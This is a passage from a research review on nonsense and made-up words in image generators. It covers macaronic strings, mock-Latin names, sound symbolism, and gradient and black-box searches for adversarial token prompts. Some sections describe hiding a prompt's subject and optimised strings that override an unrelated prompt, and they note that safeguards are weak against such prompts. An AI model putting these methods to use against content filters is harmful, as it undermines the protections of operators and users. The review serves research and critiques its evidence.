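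Millière also joined words from a single language. *Happeerful* combines "happy" and "cheerful", and *lovssionate* combines "loving" and "compassionate". He used them in prompts such as "A very happeerful person" and showed sample pictures from DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, a smaller generator of a different design. People could probably guess what these words mean, so he considered them less relevant as attacks.

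English portmanteaus raise the question of how a model handles blended words. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) cites evidence that language models of that period handled such words poorly. The paper suggests that GPT-2, which produced "Pizza-Pocalypse", may have learned *-pocalypse* as an ending and attached it to "pizza" without any notion of blending two words. An image model could similarly respond to each fragment without recognizing the blend, since *happ* and *eerful* might each suggest a smiling person. English portmanteaus would make a useful comparison for macaronic strings because they join fragments without using foreign vocabulary. If the portmanteaus worked much better than the macaronic strings, the weak point of macaronic prompting would be the model's knowledge of foreign words.

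### How good the evidence is

Millière calls his experiments preliminary. He shows a few pictures per string, most of them from DALL-E 2 and the rest from DALL-E mini, where several of the strings failed. He gives no success rates, and he did not ask people who hadn't seen the prompts to name what was in the pictures. He is probably right that the method is more reliable than copying gibberish from pictures, but he did not measure the difference.

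Four pictures are too few to estimate a success rate. A string that produced birds only 47% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing four birds out of four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Millière says that he did not cherry-pick the sample pictures for the other subjects, which helps, but he doesn't say how he chose the strings or how many he discarded. If someone tried five butterfly strings and reported only the best one, the result would be accurate for that string but misleading about how well the method works.

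On the other hand, Millière chose each subject before he saw any pictures, which is a big advantage over *Apoploe vesrreaitais*, where people looked for an explanation after the birds had appeared. He shows DALL-E 2 pictures for nine subjects, including birds, each made with a single made-up word as the whole prompt. If a random string had a 1 in 20 chance of producing a subject named in advance, which seems generous, nine successes by luck would take about 180 attempts on average. It is much more plausible that the method works at least some of the time.

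The evidence does not support his suggestion that people can make strings for "virtually any subject". His subjects are mostly common, easily drawn things, and he used only five languages, including English, all European and written in the Latin alphabet. He expected that pieces from lesser-known languages would make the strings harder for people to read. They might also make the strings less effective, at least for models that rely on the original CLIP. In the test by Geigle and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy was 9% for well-resourced languages but only about 4% for those with few resources, even though it had fewer labels to choose from in the low-resource languages.

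### A controlled test

Most of the materials for a proper test already exist. An experimenter could choose 50 harmless nouns from Saxon and Wang's list, which includes "bird" and "airplane", and add French and Italian translations. Nouns whose translations look like the English word should be left out. A program would then build five strings per noun by a fixed rule, so that nobody could tune them or drop the failures. Each string would get 20 pictures. The same models would also draw pictures for several comparison prompts:

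- the English noun, to show how well the model can do
- each foreign noun alone, to show which languages it knows
- a string with pieces from four unrelated nouns, such as *bird* in German and *cliff* in Italian
- the letters of the macaronic string in random order

The most important comparison is with the string of unrelated pieces, which is as long and looks as foreign as the string built from words for "bird". If it produced birds nearly as often, the shared meaning of the pieces would not explain the effect.

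People who had not seen the prompts would name the main thing in each picture. A program could score far more pictures. For example, Matsuhira and colleagues calculated CLIP's image-text similarity for 10,000 pictures, each paired with its own prompt, and again with the prompts shuffled. A score of 0.15 best separated the two groups, so any picture above 0.15 for "bird" would count as showing a bird. But they scored the pictures with the same version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts. A test of made-up words should avoid this, because the scoring model might share the generator's mistakes.

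A model can draw consistent pictures for a word and still get its meaning wrong. Saxon and Wang found, for example, that DALL-E 2 regularly drew desert or Mediterranean scenery for the Hebrew word for "eye". The main result should therefore be the share of strings that produce their intended subject in, say, at least 15 of 20 pictures. With 250 strings and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because strings for the same noun are likely to succeed or fail together.

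Nobody appears to have published such a test. Fraser's experiment is the closest, but it was about English sound clusters and measured only how consistent the pictures were, not whether they showed an intended subject. Ye, Liu and colleagues reported in *MacPrompt* (2026) that existing safeguards are poorly prepared for varied adversarial prompts, including cross-lingual ones.

Millière's results are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to particular models. It is not known whether the method works on current generators, but there is some reason to expect that it might. Geigle and colleagues also tested mSigLIP, an image-text model that Google trained on captions in many languages. In the well-resourced languages, it chose the right label 57% of the time, compared with 9% for the original CLIP. An encoder that has learned words like *uccelli* and *pájaros* this well may also recognize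 pieces of them. But it may also be better at telling real words from jumbled ones, which could make the method less effective, and only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

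## Made-up words that work by resembling real ones in form or sound

Macaronic strings contain pieces of real words for the thing the writer wants to see. Millière also invented words that merely look as if they belong to a familiar class, such as the Latin names of species, and called this evocative prompting. These words need not contain a meaningful piece of any real word, because in his view the effect comes from letter combinations that are common across the class.

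### Imitation species, medicines and towns

Biologists give every species a two-word, Latin-looking name, such as *Turdus merula* for the common blackbird. When Millière invented names in this style, both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini drew organisms. Building the names around English words gave him some control over the kind of animal. He could also easily imitate the names of medicines, such as *vacyloraxin* and *walbotricypofen*, and his made-up place names produced scenes typical of the country whose language they resembled.

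| Made-up name | What it imitates | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|---|
| *Woldenbüchel* | A German place name | A German or Austrian village |
| *Valtorigiano* | An Italian place name | An old Italian town |
| *Beaussoncour* | A French place name | A historic French town |
| *watosus swimensis* | A species name, with pieces of "water" and "swimming" | Aquatic animals |
| *flyosus wingensis* | A species name, with pieces of "flying" and "winged" | Flying insects |
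| *cutiosus adorablensis* | A species name, with pieces of "cute" and "adorable" | Cute mammals |

These strings select a category because the letters they borrow are typical of it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of captions containing a word ending in *-ensis* belong to pictures of plants, 35% to pictures of insects and 20% to pictures of other animals. The ending then makes an organism almost certain, but no one kind is more likely than not. The rest of the string still influences which organism appears. One mock-Latin name may produce beetles in every run and another may produce ferns, but the person who invents the name can't predict which.

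English word pieces narrow down what the generator draws but don't determine the exact object. "Fly" and "wing" fit birds at least as well as insects, yet *flyosus wingensis* produced insects. Strings built from English pieces also hide their subject less well than macaronic strings do, since most people could guess that *watosus swimensis* has something to do with swimming.

Millière gives no success rates for his mock-Latin names or his macaronic words, but chance is a bigger problem for the mock Latin because any plant or animal counts as a success, rather than a specific one such as a butterfly. Meaningless strings sometimes produce organisms anyway, as *Callmas* did for Janelle Shane. Measuring how much the Latin endings contribute would require comparing how often mock-Latin names and equally long strings without such endings produce organisms.

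Evocative prompting may also help explain *Apoploe vesrreaitais*, a phrase of two long, rare-looking words. The look of both words together may have led DALL-E 2 to draw an organism, while the tokens "apo" and "plo" in the first word may have made that organism a bird.

### Tokens, spelling patterns and sounds

A made-up word can resemble real words in at least three ways that might affect the image, and most discussions don't distinguish them. The simplest is sharing tokens with real words. "Swim" is a common word, so CLIP's tokenizer may keep it whole inside *swimensis*. The text encoder then receives a token that appeared in many training captions about water.

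A shared spelling pattern is a looser kind of resemblance. The encoder processes tokens in order and in context, so it can learn that a certain kind of sequence, such as two rare words with Latin endings, usually accompanies a picture of an organism, even if no single token has that association.

Sound symbolism is an even looser form of resemblance. In many languages, certain speech sounds are more common in words with certain meanings, and people make similar associations with words they have never heard before. An image generator takes text rather than sound as input, but spelling roughly records sound, so an encoder could learn these tendencies from the letters in captions. A made-up word could then affect the image without resembling any particular word or class of words.

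All three would work through tokens, but they predict different results when someone alters a string. Nobody seems to have tried changing *swimensis* to *swymensis*, which would break up "swim" but keep the Latin look. If the pictures still showed animals but not aquatic ones, the token would be responsible for the water and the spelling pattern for the animals.

Millière's place names can't show whether a model is responding to tokens or to overall patterns, because they also contain pieces of real words. *Beaussoncour*, for instance, includes the French words *beau* and *cour*. His macaronic string *voiscellpajaraux* is more informative, because it contains pieces of words for birds but DALL-E mini drew houses for it. Millière suggests that the model produced French-looking architecture because the string looks French. If he is right, the overall pattern outweighed the pieces, though he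 proposed this explanation only after seeing the images.

### Crungus

About a month after the claim that DALL-E 2 had a hidden vocabulary, a creature called Crungus appeared, Felton reported for IFLScience. The comedian Guy Kelly had typed the made-up word into an image generator, which repeatedly produced the same sort of monster. According to Analytics Insight's *AI is Creating Digital Cryptids Back to Back!*, he wanted to see whether a nonsense word "that sounded like a concrete thing in my head" would give consistent results.

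The pictures closely resembled the mask of Krampus, a horned figure from Alpine folklore. But the word "Krampus" produced different pictures in Craiyon, the renamed DALL-E mini, according to an older copy of Wikipedia's article on Crungus at iiab.live. So "Crungus" probably did not work as a misspelling of "Krampus". Kelly guessed that the ending *-rungus* was responsible, because the heavy metal performer Oderus Urungus resembles the creature in the pictures.

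Fraser proposes an explanation based on phonesthemes, clusters of sounds that recur in words with related meanings, such as the *gl-* in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter". *Crungus* starts like "crash" and "crumble", contains the *-ung-* of "fungus" and "dungeon", and ends in the *-us* of Latin species names. In Fraser's view, these associations together suggest one kind of creature. He states that no training dataset contained the word, but does not describe a search for it.

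### Fraser's 200 constructed words

If Fraser is right, other words made from phonesthemes should also give consistent pictures. He built 200 of them from 10 beginnings such as *cr-* and *sn-*, 10 middles such as *-ash-* and *-oom-*, and eight endings such as *-oid* and *-ling*. Random pronounceable strings and strings of consonants were the controls. Four words that already had visual associations (*crungus*, "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom") brought the total to 354. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 16 pictures for each string from the prompt "a [string]".

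Fraser's score, Purity@1, is the share of a string's pictures whose closest match came from the same string. A string that produces the same thing every time can still score low if another string also produces that thing. Suppose three strings produce four pictures each, the first always of teapots and the other two always of robins. Every teapot's closest match is another teapot, so the first string scores 1. Every robin's closest match is another robin, but only three of the seven other robins came from the same string, so each robin string should score about 3/7, or 0.43.

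The phonestheme words averaged 0.371 and the random pronounceable strings 0.209. That is about 5.9 pictures out of 16 compared with 3.3. The size of the effect, Cohen's *d*, is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (0.371 − 0.209) / 0.294 ≈ 0.55

By convention, this is a medium effect. The medians also differ (5 of 16 pictures compared with 1), so the gap is not due to just a few exceptional strings.

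Seven of the 200 phonestheme words (3.5%) got a perfect score of 1, compared with 2% of the nonsense strings in each control group. If the true rate for phonestheme words were also 2%, a sample of 200 would still include seven or more perfect scores about 11% of the time. So the study provides some evidence that phonestheme words give more consistent pictures on average, but hardly any that they are more likely to get a perfect score.

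Fraser nevertheless gives most attention to three of the perfect words, which he considers new visual concepts made from sound alone:

- *snudgeoid*, which produced robots
- *crashax*, which produced dune buggies
- *broomix*, which produced characters in the style of Franco-Belgian comics

He had disqualified *crashor* and *groomus* because they contain "crash" and "groom". By the same rule, he should have disqualified *crashax* and *broomix*, which contain "crash" and "broom". That would leave only one of the 200 words, *snudgeoid*.

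*Snudgeoid* does not clearly support his account either. He attributes the robots partly to *-oid*, as in "android", but 26 of his words end in *-oid*. If the ending usually produced robots, some of *snudgeoid*'s pictures would probably have most closely matched robots from other strings, and its score would have been below 1. He also calls *-ix* perhaps the strongest phonestheme in the experiment because of comic-book names like Asterix, but words in *-ix* had the lowest average score of the eight endings (0.295). Without looking at the pictures, we can't tell whether *-ix* has little effect or whether many of these words produced similar cartoon characters, so that pictures from one word often matched those from another.

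The four known words show the same weakness in the measure. Their average was 0.672, and "mushroom" scored 1, so the other three averaged about 0.56. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can presumably draw a fungus, but pictures of fungi often look like mushrooms. *Crungus* did not get a perfect score.

### What else could explain the gap

Real words inside the strings may account for part of the difference between the averages. Fraser's dictionary check removed a string only if the whole string was a word. By a rough count, more than 20 of the 100 combinations of a beginning and a middle are ordinary English words, including "broom", "sloth", "broth" and "skunk". He looked for real words and names inside a string only if it had scored 1, so strings with other scores remained in the average even if they contained real words.

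If a fifth of the phonestheme words contained a real word and averaged 0.67, like the four known words, the rest would average about 0.30. Real words would then account for nearly half of the gap over the random strings. Phonesthemes might explain the rest, but the groups also differ in other ways. The phonestheme words have five to nine letters and the random strings only three to five, so the phonestheme words probably have more tokens to influence the picture. Several of the endings are also ordinary suffixes, as in *duckling* (a small duck) and *humanoid* (resembling a human), and the encoder could have learned their meanings from the tokens without any sensitivity to sound.

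The results for individual opening clusters are too noisy to show which ones matter. Words beginning with *cr-* averaged 0.473 and those beginning with *gl-* averaged 0.273, but each average comes from only about 20 strings, and some difference between the best and worst of ten groups would be expected by chance. The *cr-* words also include the ones that contain "crash".

Fraser's study is a single-author preprint about one model from 2022, and he acknowledges that the effect may not extend to other models. The most useful follow-up would be easy to run. It would compare strings beginning with *cr-* and *sn-* to strings that have the same endings and lengths but beginnings with no known shared meaning, and it would leave out every string that contains a real word. If the *cr-* and *sn-* strings still gave more consistent pictures, tokens from whole words and suffixes could not be the reason.

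### Kiki and bouba

Psychologists have studied sound symbolism in people for nearly a century. When people see a jagged shape and a rounded one and are told that one is called Kiki and the other Bouba, about 95% choose Kiki for the jagged shape. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion make the same association. Their made-up words had no species endings and were not deliberately built from pieces of real words, so they come closer than Fraser's to isolating sound symbolism.

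They divided the letters by the sounds they usually stand for:

| | Consonants | Vowels |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | p, t, k, s, h, x | e, i |
| Round | b, d, g, m, n, l | o, u |
| Used in both classes | none | a |

Each made-up word has three syllables, the last of which repeats the first, as in *kitaki* and *bodubo*. Six consonants and three vowels give 18 syllables per class. Choosing one syllable for both ends and one for the middle gives 18 × 18 = 324 words per class, or 648 in total. Each word filled the gap in the prompt "a 3D rendering of a ... shaped object", and Stable Diffusion 2 generated 50 images for each word.

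To score a word, they took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "round" and "plump". Subtracting the sum of the round adjectives' embeddings from the sum of the sharp ones gives a direction in CLIP's space from round to sharp. The score of a word w is

γ(w) = v(w) · a

where a is that direction, scaled to length 1, and v(w) is the embedding of the word or the average embedding of its pictures, also scaled to length 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two dimensions and a was (0.71, −0.71). If *kitaki* had the vector (0.8, 0.6), its score would be about 0.14. If *bodubo* had (0.6, 0.8), its score would be about −0.14.

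A randomly chosen sharp word scored higher than a randomly chosen round word 74% of the time for Stable Diffusion's pictures and 77% of the time for CLIP's text embeddings. Guessing would give 50%. The figures for three other image generators were lower (59% to 63%), though Alper and Averbuch-Elor used only one picture per word for those. They also ran a corner-detection program on the Stable Diffusion pictures. This avoids scoring the pictures with the same kind of CLIP model that had encoded the prompts. The program found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures for sharp words and 11.47 in pictures for round words. The difference is statistically very clear because it comes from 32,400 pictures, but it is only about one corner per picture.

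People found the difference hard to see. In a survey, 100 people matched *kiki* and *bouba* to pairs of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion and were correct 73% of the time. Another 75 people did the same for other sharp and round words and were correct only 55% of the time. Alper and Averbuch-Elor give more weight to a statistical model's estimate of 78% for the second group. That estimate is hard to reconcile with 55% correct answers and may describe one reference question instead of the average. The raw figure is also a better guide to what somebody would get from such a prompt, which is a slight tendency towards a sharper or rounder object.

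Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion captions from the model's training data and found only 12 that contained both *kiki* and *bouba*, so the better result for these words is unlikely to come from the model having learned about the famous experiment. But each word could have its own associations. Kiki, for instance, is a common nickname.

### Letters, meanings and the part that pictures play

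Alper and Averbuch-Elor ran the same test on four encoders trained only on text. The two larger ones scored 76% and 74%, about the same as CLIP and Stable Diffusion, while the two smaller ones scored close to chance. So an encoder can associate *kitaki* with "spiky" without being trained on images, perhaps because English words for sharp things tend to contain certain letters.

They also reversed the test by ranking thousands of real English words by their similarity to the sharp or round made-up words. When they used Stable Diffusion's pictures for the made-up words, the sharpest nouns included "shard", "kite", "hexagon" and "triangle", and the roundest included "butterball", "yolk" and "turnip". When they used CLIP's text embeddings, the sharpest included "task", "exit", "prefix" and "asker", which have many sharp letters but don't name sharp things. Much of the similarity in CLIP's text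 embeddings may therefore reflect spelling, which would be less of a problem for the comparison based on pictures.

The design can't show which letters matter, because every word is purely sharp or purely round. If only *k* had an effect, words starting with *p* would also get somewhat higher scores, since many of them have a *k* in the middle. The design also doesn't rule out an effect of tokens. *Hatiha* begins with "hat", and the tokenizer may keep those letters together. Alper and Averbuch-Elor leave open whether the models have learned associations with letters or something deeper about sound.

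Later studies that start from pictures have found less evidence that models link sounds to shapes. Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, showed four models 17 pairs of jagged and rounded shapes and had them choose among made-up syllables. CLIP and GPT-4o tended to choose the expected syllables, but the other two models did not. The effect in CLIP disappeared when the researchers compared its scores for all the syllables instead of only its top choice. When GPT-4o could join two syllables, it answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for rounded ones.

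In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) repeated the work more thoroughly on two versions of CLIP. They used ten different prompts and several sets of made-up words, including words built by Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method. They counted a success only if the model matched both shapes in a pair to suitable words. The models did this about 80% of the time with real adjectives such as "spiky", but mostly performed at chance level with made-up words. They often picked the same few words whatever the shape.

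These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to. Alper and Averbuch-Elor looked for a small average tendency across hundreds of words, which can easily leave a model's first choice among many options unchanged. They also went from text to pictures, as a generator does when somebody types in a made-up word. The later studies went from pictures to text and used abstract line drawings, which CLIP may handle poorly. Still, the later studies make it unlikely that CLIP associates sounds and shapes as strongly as people do.

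A Japanese replication suggests that the models learn spelling patterns from a particular language. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, Iida and Funakura applied Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method to Japanese models in 2024 and did not find the expected effect, although Japanese speakers show it very strongly. The method counts *p* as sharp, but Japanese words such as *pocha-pocha* ("chubby") associate it with roundness. A model trained on Japanese words would plausibly make the same association.

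Some models therefore learn sound symbolism from text, but the effect is weak. It could make an object slightly rounder, but it can't plausibly explain why a string produces birds or an old Italian town. Tokens and spelling patterns are much better explanations for such specific results. Most of this evidence comes from CLIP and from image generators released by 2023. It is unclear whether newer generators that process prompts with a large language model respond the same way.

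### Drawing a nonword through similar words

Some made-up words resemble one or two real words enough to bring them to mind. Alper and Averbuch-Elor noticed that such words sometimes produced pictures of familiar things. A program that looked for the English word closest to both the spelling of *donudo* and the pictures it produced returned "doughnut". The program always returns some word, so a single match is weak evidence, but *donudo* shares its first four letters with "donut".

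Matsuhira and colleagues tried to produce this effect on purpose. They wanted a system that draws what people might imagine on hearing a nonword, for uses such as inventing brand names, and they assumed that people think of similar-sounding words. Their main examples were these:

| Nonword | Similar-sounding words |
|---|---|
| *calve*, pronounced to rhyme with "have" | "calf" and "cave" |
| *broin* | "brain" and "bone" |
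| *blour* | "flower" and "flour" |

Ordinary Stable Diffusion receives no information about pronunciation, so Matsuhira and colleagues replaced its text encoder with one that takes phonetic symbols as input. The new encoder places a nonword among the real words it sounds like. An earlier version always put *calve* next to "calf", which was more common than "cave" in its training captions. They therefore retrained the encoder on 5,496 nouns and noun phrases, with each word appearing about equally often.

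The encoder's output was not in the form that Stable Diffusion needs, because it described the whole phrase with one compressed vector instead of one vector per token. Matsuhira and colleagues solved this by finding the real words nearest to the nonword and working out which weighted mixture of them came closest to its compressed vector. They then mixed the full embeddings of those words in the same proportions:

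e(nonword) = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₖeₖ

Here e₁ to eₖ are the full embeddings of the k nearest words and α₁ to αₖ are their weights. The mixture was most accurate with 200 words.

The researchers tested the system on 242 nonwords that lay about midway between their two nearest words, generating ten pictures for each. With k at 200 words, both concepts appeared together in at least two pictures for 62% of the nonwords, the same rate as when the researchers mixed the embeddings of two real nouns equally. The rate rose to 71% with k at 1,000 words, but those pictures were very abstract. The researchers warn that their detection program could have mistaken abstract shapes for the two concepts.

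The pictures of *calve* show that a generator can blend the words a nonword sounds like if its encoder is built for that purpose, but not that an ordinary generator does so, since its encoder receives only the spelling. Matsuhira and colleagues left for later work whether their pictures match what people imagine. Researchers could test this by asking people what *broin* brings to mind before showing them any pictures, then checking how often those things appear in images made with the special encoder and with ordinary Stable Diffusion.

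## Strings found by automatic search

People made the strings described so far by guessing what a model would respond to, and when a string failed they had to invent another. A program can instead make thousands of small changes to a string and keep those that bring it closer to a target. The resulting strings often look stranger than *Apoploe vesrreaitais*, but whoever runs the search chooses the image's subject in advance.

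### What the program looks for

Suppose somebody has a photograph of a butterfly and wants a string that produces similar pictures. CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding e. The program then looks for the token sequence S′ that maximises

cos(f(S′), e)

where f is the text encoder and cos is cosine similarity. The target e can also be the embedding of a caption, such as "a butterfly on a leaf". In that case the program looks for different text that CLIP places near the caption.

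When the target is a picture, researchers call the task prompt inversion, and most of them are not trying to attack anything. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives two motives, finding a starting point for one's own prompts and learning what a model associates with a picture.

Checking every token sequence is impractical. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 10²¹ years.

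The usual way to search such a large space is gradient descent. The program calculates how a tiny change to each number in the input would alter the score, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats. This works on the pixels of a photograph, but not directly on text. Each token has a fixed vector, and a small step away from the vector for "leaf" leads to a point that matches no token, so nobody can type it into a text box.

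Two simple workarounds do badly. The first is to let the vectors move freely and feed them straight into the generator, which requires access to the generator's internal values. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, using eight vectors per picture. On pictures from the web, the generated images had an average similarity of only 0.41 to the targets, compared with 0.70 for prompts made of real tokens, even though CLIP and the generator used the same text encoder. The second workaround is to swap each vector for the nearest token at the end. By then the vectors may be far from any token, so the swap can ruin the result.

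### Searching with gradients

Wen and colleagues combined the two ideas in a white-box method called PEZ. It keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt and repeats three steps:

1. Find the real token nearest to each continuous vector.
2. Run those real tokens through the text encoder and calculate the gradient of the loss, which is 1 − cos(f(S′), e).
3. Use that gradient to update the continuous vectors and leave the tokens themselves alone.

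A toy example shows why the continuous copy helps. The vocabulary has three tokens, "stone" at (1, 0), "wing" at (0, 1) and "soup" at (−1, 0), and a picture of a bird is at e = (0.6, 0.8). The prompt is one token long, and the encoder returns that token's vector unchanged. All these vectors have length 1, so from a token p, similarity to the picture rises fastest in the direction e − (p · e)p. The step size is 0.75.

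The search starts at "stone", whose similarity to the picture is 0.6. The direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), so the first update moves the continuous vector to

(1, 0) + 0.75 × (0, 0.8) = (1, 0.6)

The nearest token is still "stone", at a distance of 0.6, while "wing" is 1.08 away. A method that went back to the nearest token after every update would keep returning to (1, 0). PEZ keeps (1, 0.6) and calculates the direction at "stone" again, which takes the vector to (1, 1.2). Now "wing" is nearest, and the similarity rises to 0.8, the highest possible with this vocabulary.

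A third update makes the result worse. The direction at "wing" is (0.6, 0), which moves the vector to (1.45, 1.2), closer to "stone" than to "wing". Williams and colleagues saw similar swings in real runs of PEZ, where the average prompt was much worse than the best one, so they kept the best prompt from each run instead of the last.

Wen and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of four collections, ran 3,000 updates per picture, and gave the resulting prompts to Stable Diffusion 2. They used a larger CLIP model, not used in the search, to compare the new images with the original pictures. They mainly compared their method with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000.

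| Method | Tokens | Web pictures | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |

Eight tokens found by search did nearly as well as a prompt about ten times as long, and much better than a conventional prompt of the same length. Wen and colleagues also joined the prompts for two unrelated pictures, and the generator combined their subjects. With a long prompt's embedding as the target, three or four tokens could produce images with a similar concept.

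Longer prompts always scored better during the search, but the pictures stopped improving at about 16 tokens. Beyond that length, the search was fitting the extra tokens to quirks of CLIP's score.

Williams and colleagues also found that text can match a picture well by CLIP's score and still generate the wrong picture. They took 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each and tried to recover the prompts by several methods. Every gradient or random search found text that CLIP scored as closer to the picture than the original prompt. But when they generated new pictures from the recovered text, an ordinary captioning program did about as well as PEZ and better than most of the other searches.

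They also tested greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. It did about as well as a random search over swaps that didn't use the gradient. Both found prompts close to their best within 25 steps. It isn't clear why the gradient helped PEZ so much more than GCG.

### Searching with pictures alone

PEZ needs the weights of a text encoder and a matching image encoder. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, wanted a method for generators that return only pictures. Their program proposes a set of vectors, replaces them with the nearest tokens, has the generator draw pictures from those tokens, and scores the pictures with an ordinary image classifier. The loss is

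ℓ = −log p(target class)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to, say, "lizard". Without a gradient, the program has to decide from past scores alone what to try next. The vectors that define its search space came from a public CLIP model, though Maus and colleagues note that they need not be the generator's own.

The search space is large even for a four-token prompt, because each token is represented by 768 numbers, which makes 3,072. Researchers compared two ways of choosing the next attempt. Square Attack changes about a tenth of these numbers at random and keeps the change if the score improves. TuRBO fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising candidates near the best prompt found. It widens the search area after a run of successes and narrows it after a run of failures.

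The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the targets came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Some were single classes, and others were broader groups, such as "wolf", which includes timber wolves, red wolves and coyotes. A prompt succeeded if the classifier chose the target as the most likely class for most of five pictures. TuRBO did far better than Square Attack, which succeeded for only 1.5% of the single classes and 12.7% of the broader ones in the first test. These are TuRBO's results:

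| Test | Prompts allowed per search | Single classes | Broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens | 5,000 | 18.5% of 400 | 42.0% of 150 |
| No tokens closely tied to the target | 5,000 | 58.3% of 12 | 60.0% of 20 |
| Same restriction, with tokens added before an unrelated prompt | 10,000 | 25.0% | 37.3% |

The result in the first row is worse than it may seem, because the program could have used the class names. All 400 single classes had one-token names, which would probably have worked for many of them. The program tried at most 5,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences and usually didn't find a good one.

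Maus and colleagues ran the restricted search only on classes for which the unrestricted search had already succeeded, so the second row doesn't mean that the restriction helped. If those classes were typical of the successes, a restricted search would work for roughly 11% of all single classes (0.583 × 0.185) and 25% of broader ones. They tested every token alone and excluded any that gave the target a probability above about 5%.

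The restricted prompt "louisiana argon hilton deta" produced lizards, although none of its four tokens did so alone. Another, "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken", made the generator draw aircraft even when "a picture of the ocean" followed it. The second result is easier to explain, since "wwii" suggests the Second World War and the Pegasus was a British aircraft engine of the period.

The same classifier guided the search and judged the result, so some prompts may have exploited its mistakes. Matching the classifier's top choice is also a weak measure of how good a picture looks to a person. A separate classifier or human judges would have made the percentages more convincing.

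### Why the results look like gibberish

Neither objective rewards readable text, and readable sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so a search nearly always ends on an unreadable one. Grammar also uses up tokens. In the test by Williams and colleagues, the captioning program's captions averaged 10.6 tokens, but only 5.8 without words such as "the" and "with". A search can use the remaining tokens for more clues about the picture.

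The clues are often real words. Wen and colleagues' prompt for a night scene contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main elements. Others are less direct. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in moss, GCG produced "criticalrole", the name of a web series about a fantasy game. PEZ produced *mtgnflrevealed*, which probably joins the tokens "mtg", "nfl" and "revealed". MTG is a common abbreviation for a fantasy card game with many goblins.

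*Mtgnflrevealed* looks like one invented word because tokens from the beginning or middle of a word have no space after them. A search can therefore produce made-up words by accident. As with macaronic words, the tokenizer may not split the typed string into the tokens the search found.

Researchers can ask for readable text by adding a second term to the objective:

L = (1 − λ) L_task + λ L_fluency

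Here L_task measures how far the prompt is from its target, L_fluency is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and λ sets the balance between them. Wen and colleagues used this objective for prompts to language models. Williams and colleagues tested a method with a similar fluency term for image prompts, and for the goblin it produced "character from Magic Treefolk depicting Green Elf head with smile". The phrase is easy to read, though Magic Treefolk does not seem to exist. The fluency term also improved the pictures, perhaps because it kept the search away from sequences with undeservedly high CLIP scores.

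Optimised gibberish is not quite random. The most detailed measurements come from language models, where Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token strings that made a model write a chosen sentence. A language model rated the strings about as improbable as random tokens. The difference appeared in their conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a token Y is when the token X before it is known:

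H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / p(x)]

The sum is higher when tokens combine more freely. If "oak" were always followed by "tree", that pair would add nothing to it. The result was 13.35 for random strings, 13.08 for optimised ones and 12.06 for natural prompts. These estimates depend heavily on the amount of text, so the order of the three figures matters more than their exact values. The optimised strings were more regular than the random ones, but much closer to them than to natural prompts.

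Only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and strings with more of the sentence's tokens were not significantly more successful. Strings aimed at sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki", although the sentences themselves never did. This resembles the use of "criticalrole" for a goblin.

Removing or replacing one token also made more than 70% of the working strings fail. Image prompts may be less fragile, because many different pictures count as a butterfly, while these strings had to produce an exact sentence.

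### Prompt inversion in newer generators

Since 2025, much of the work on prompt inversion has moved away from gibberish. *EDITOR* (2025) describes a method that starts from an automatic caption, adjusts its embedding to fit the picture and turns the result back into text. The resulting prompts are closer to normal sentence structure than PEZ's. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recovered more of a sentence from its embedding after training CLIP's text encoder to withstand small spelling changes.

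*PromptEvolver* (Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues, 2026) uses only ordinary language and treats the generator as a black box. A vision-language model, which takes both text and pictures as input, writes ten descriptions of the target picture, each about 50 words long. The program generates three pictures from each description and measures their similarity to the target. It then picks two good descriptions and has the vision-language model combine their most accurate parts, occasionally with a few corrections. After five rounds it has tried 60 prompts and generated 180 pictures, which takes a little over six minutes per target.

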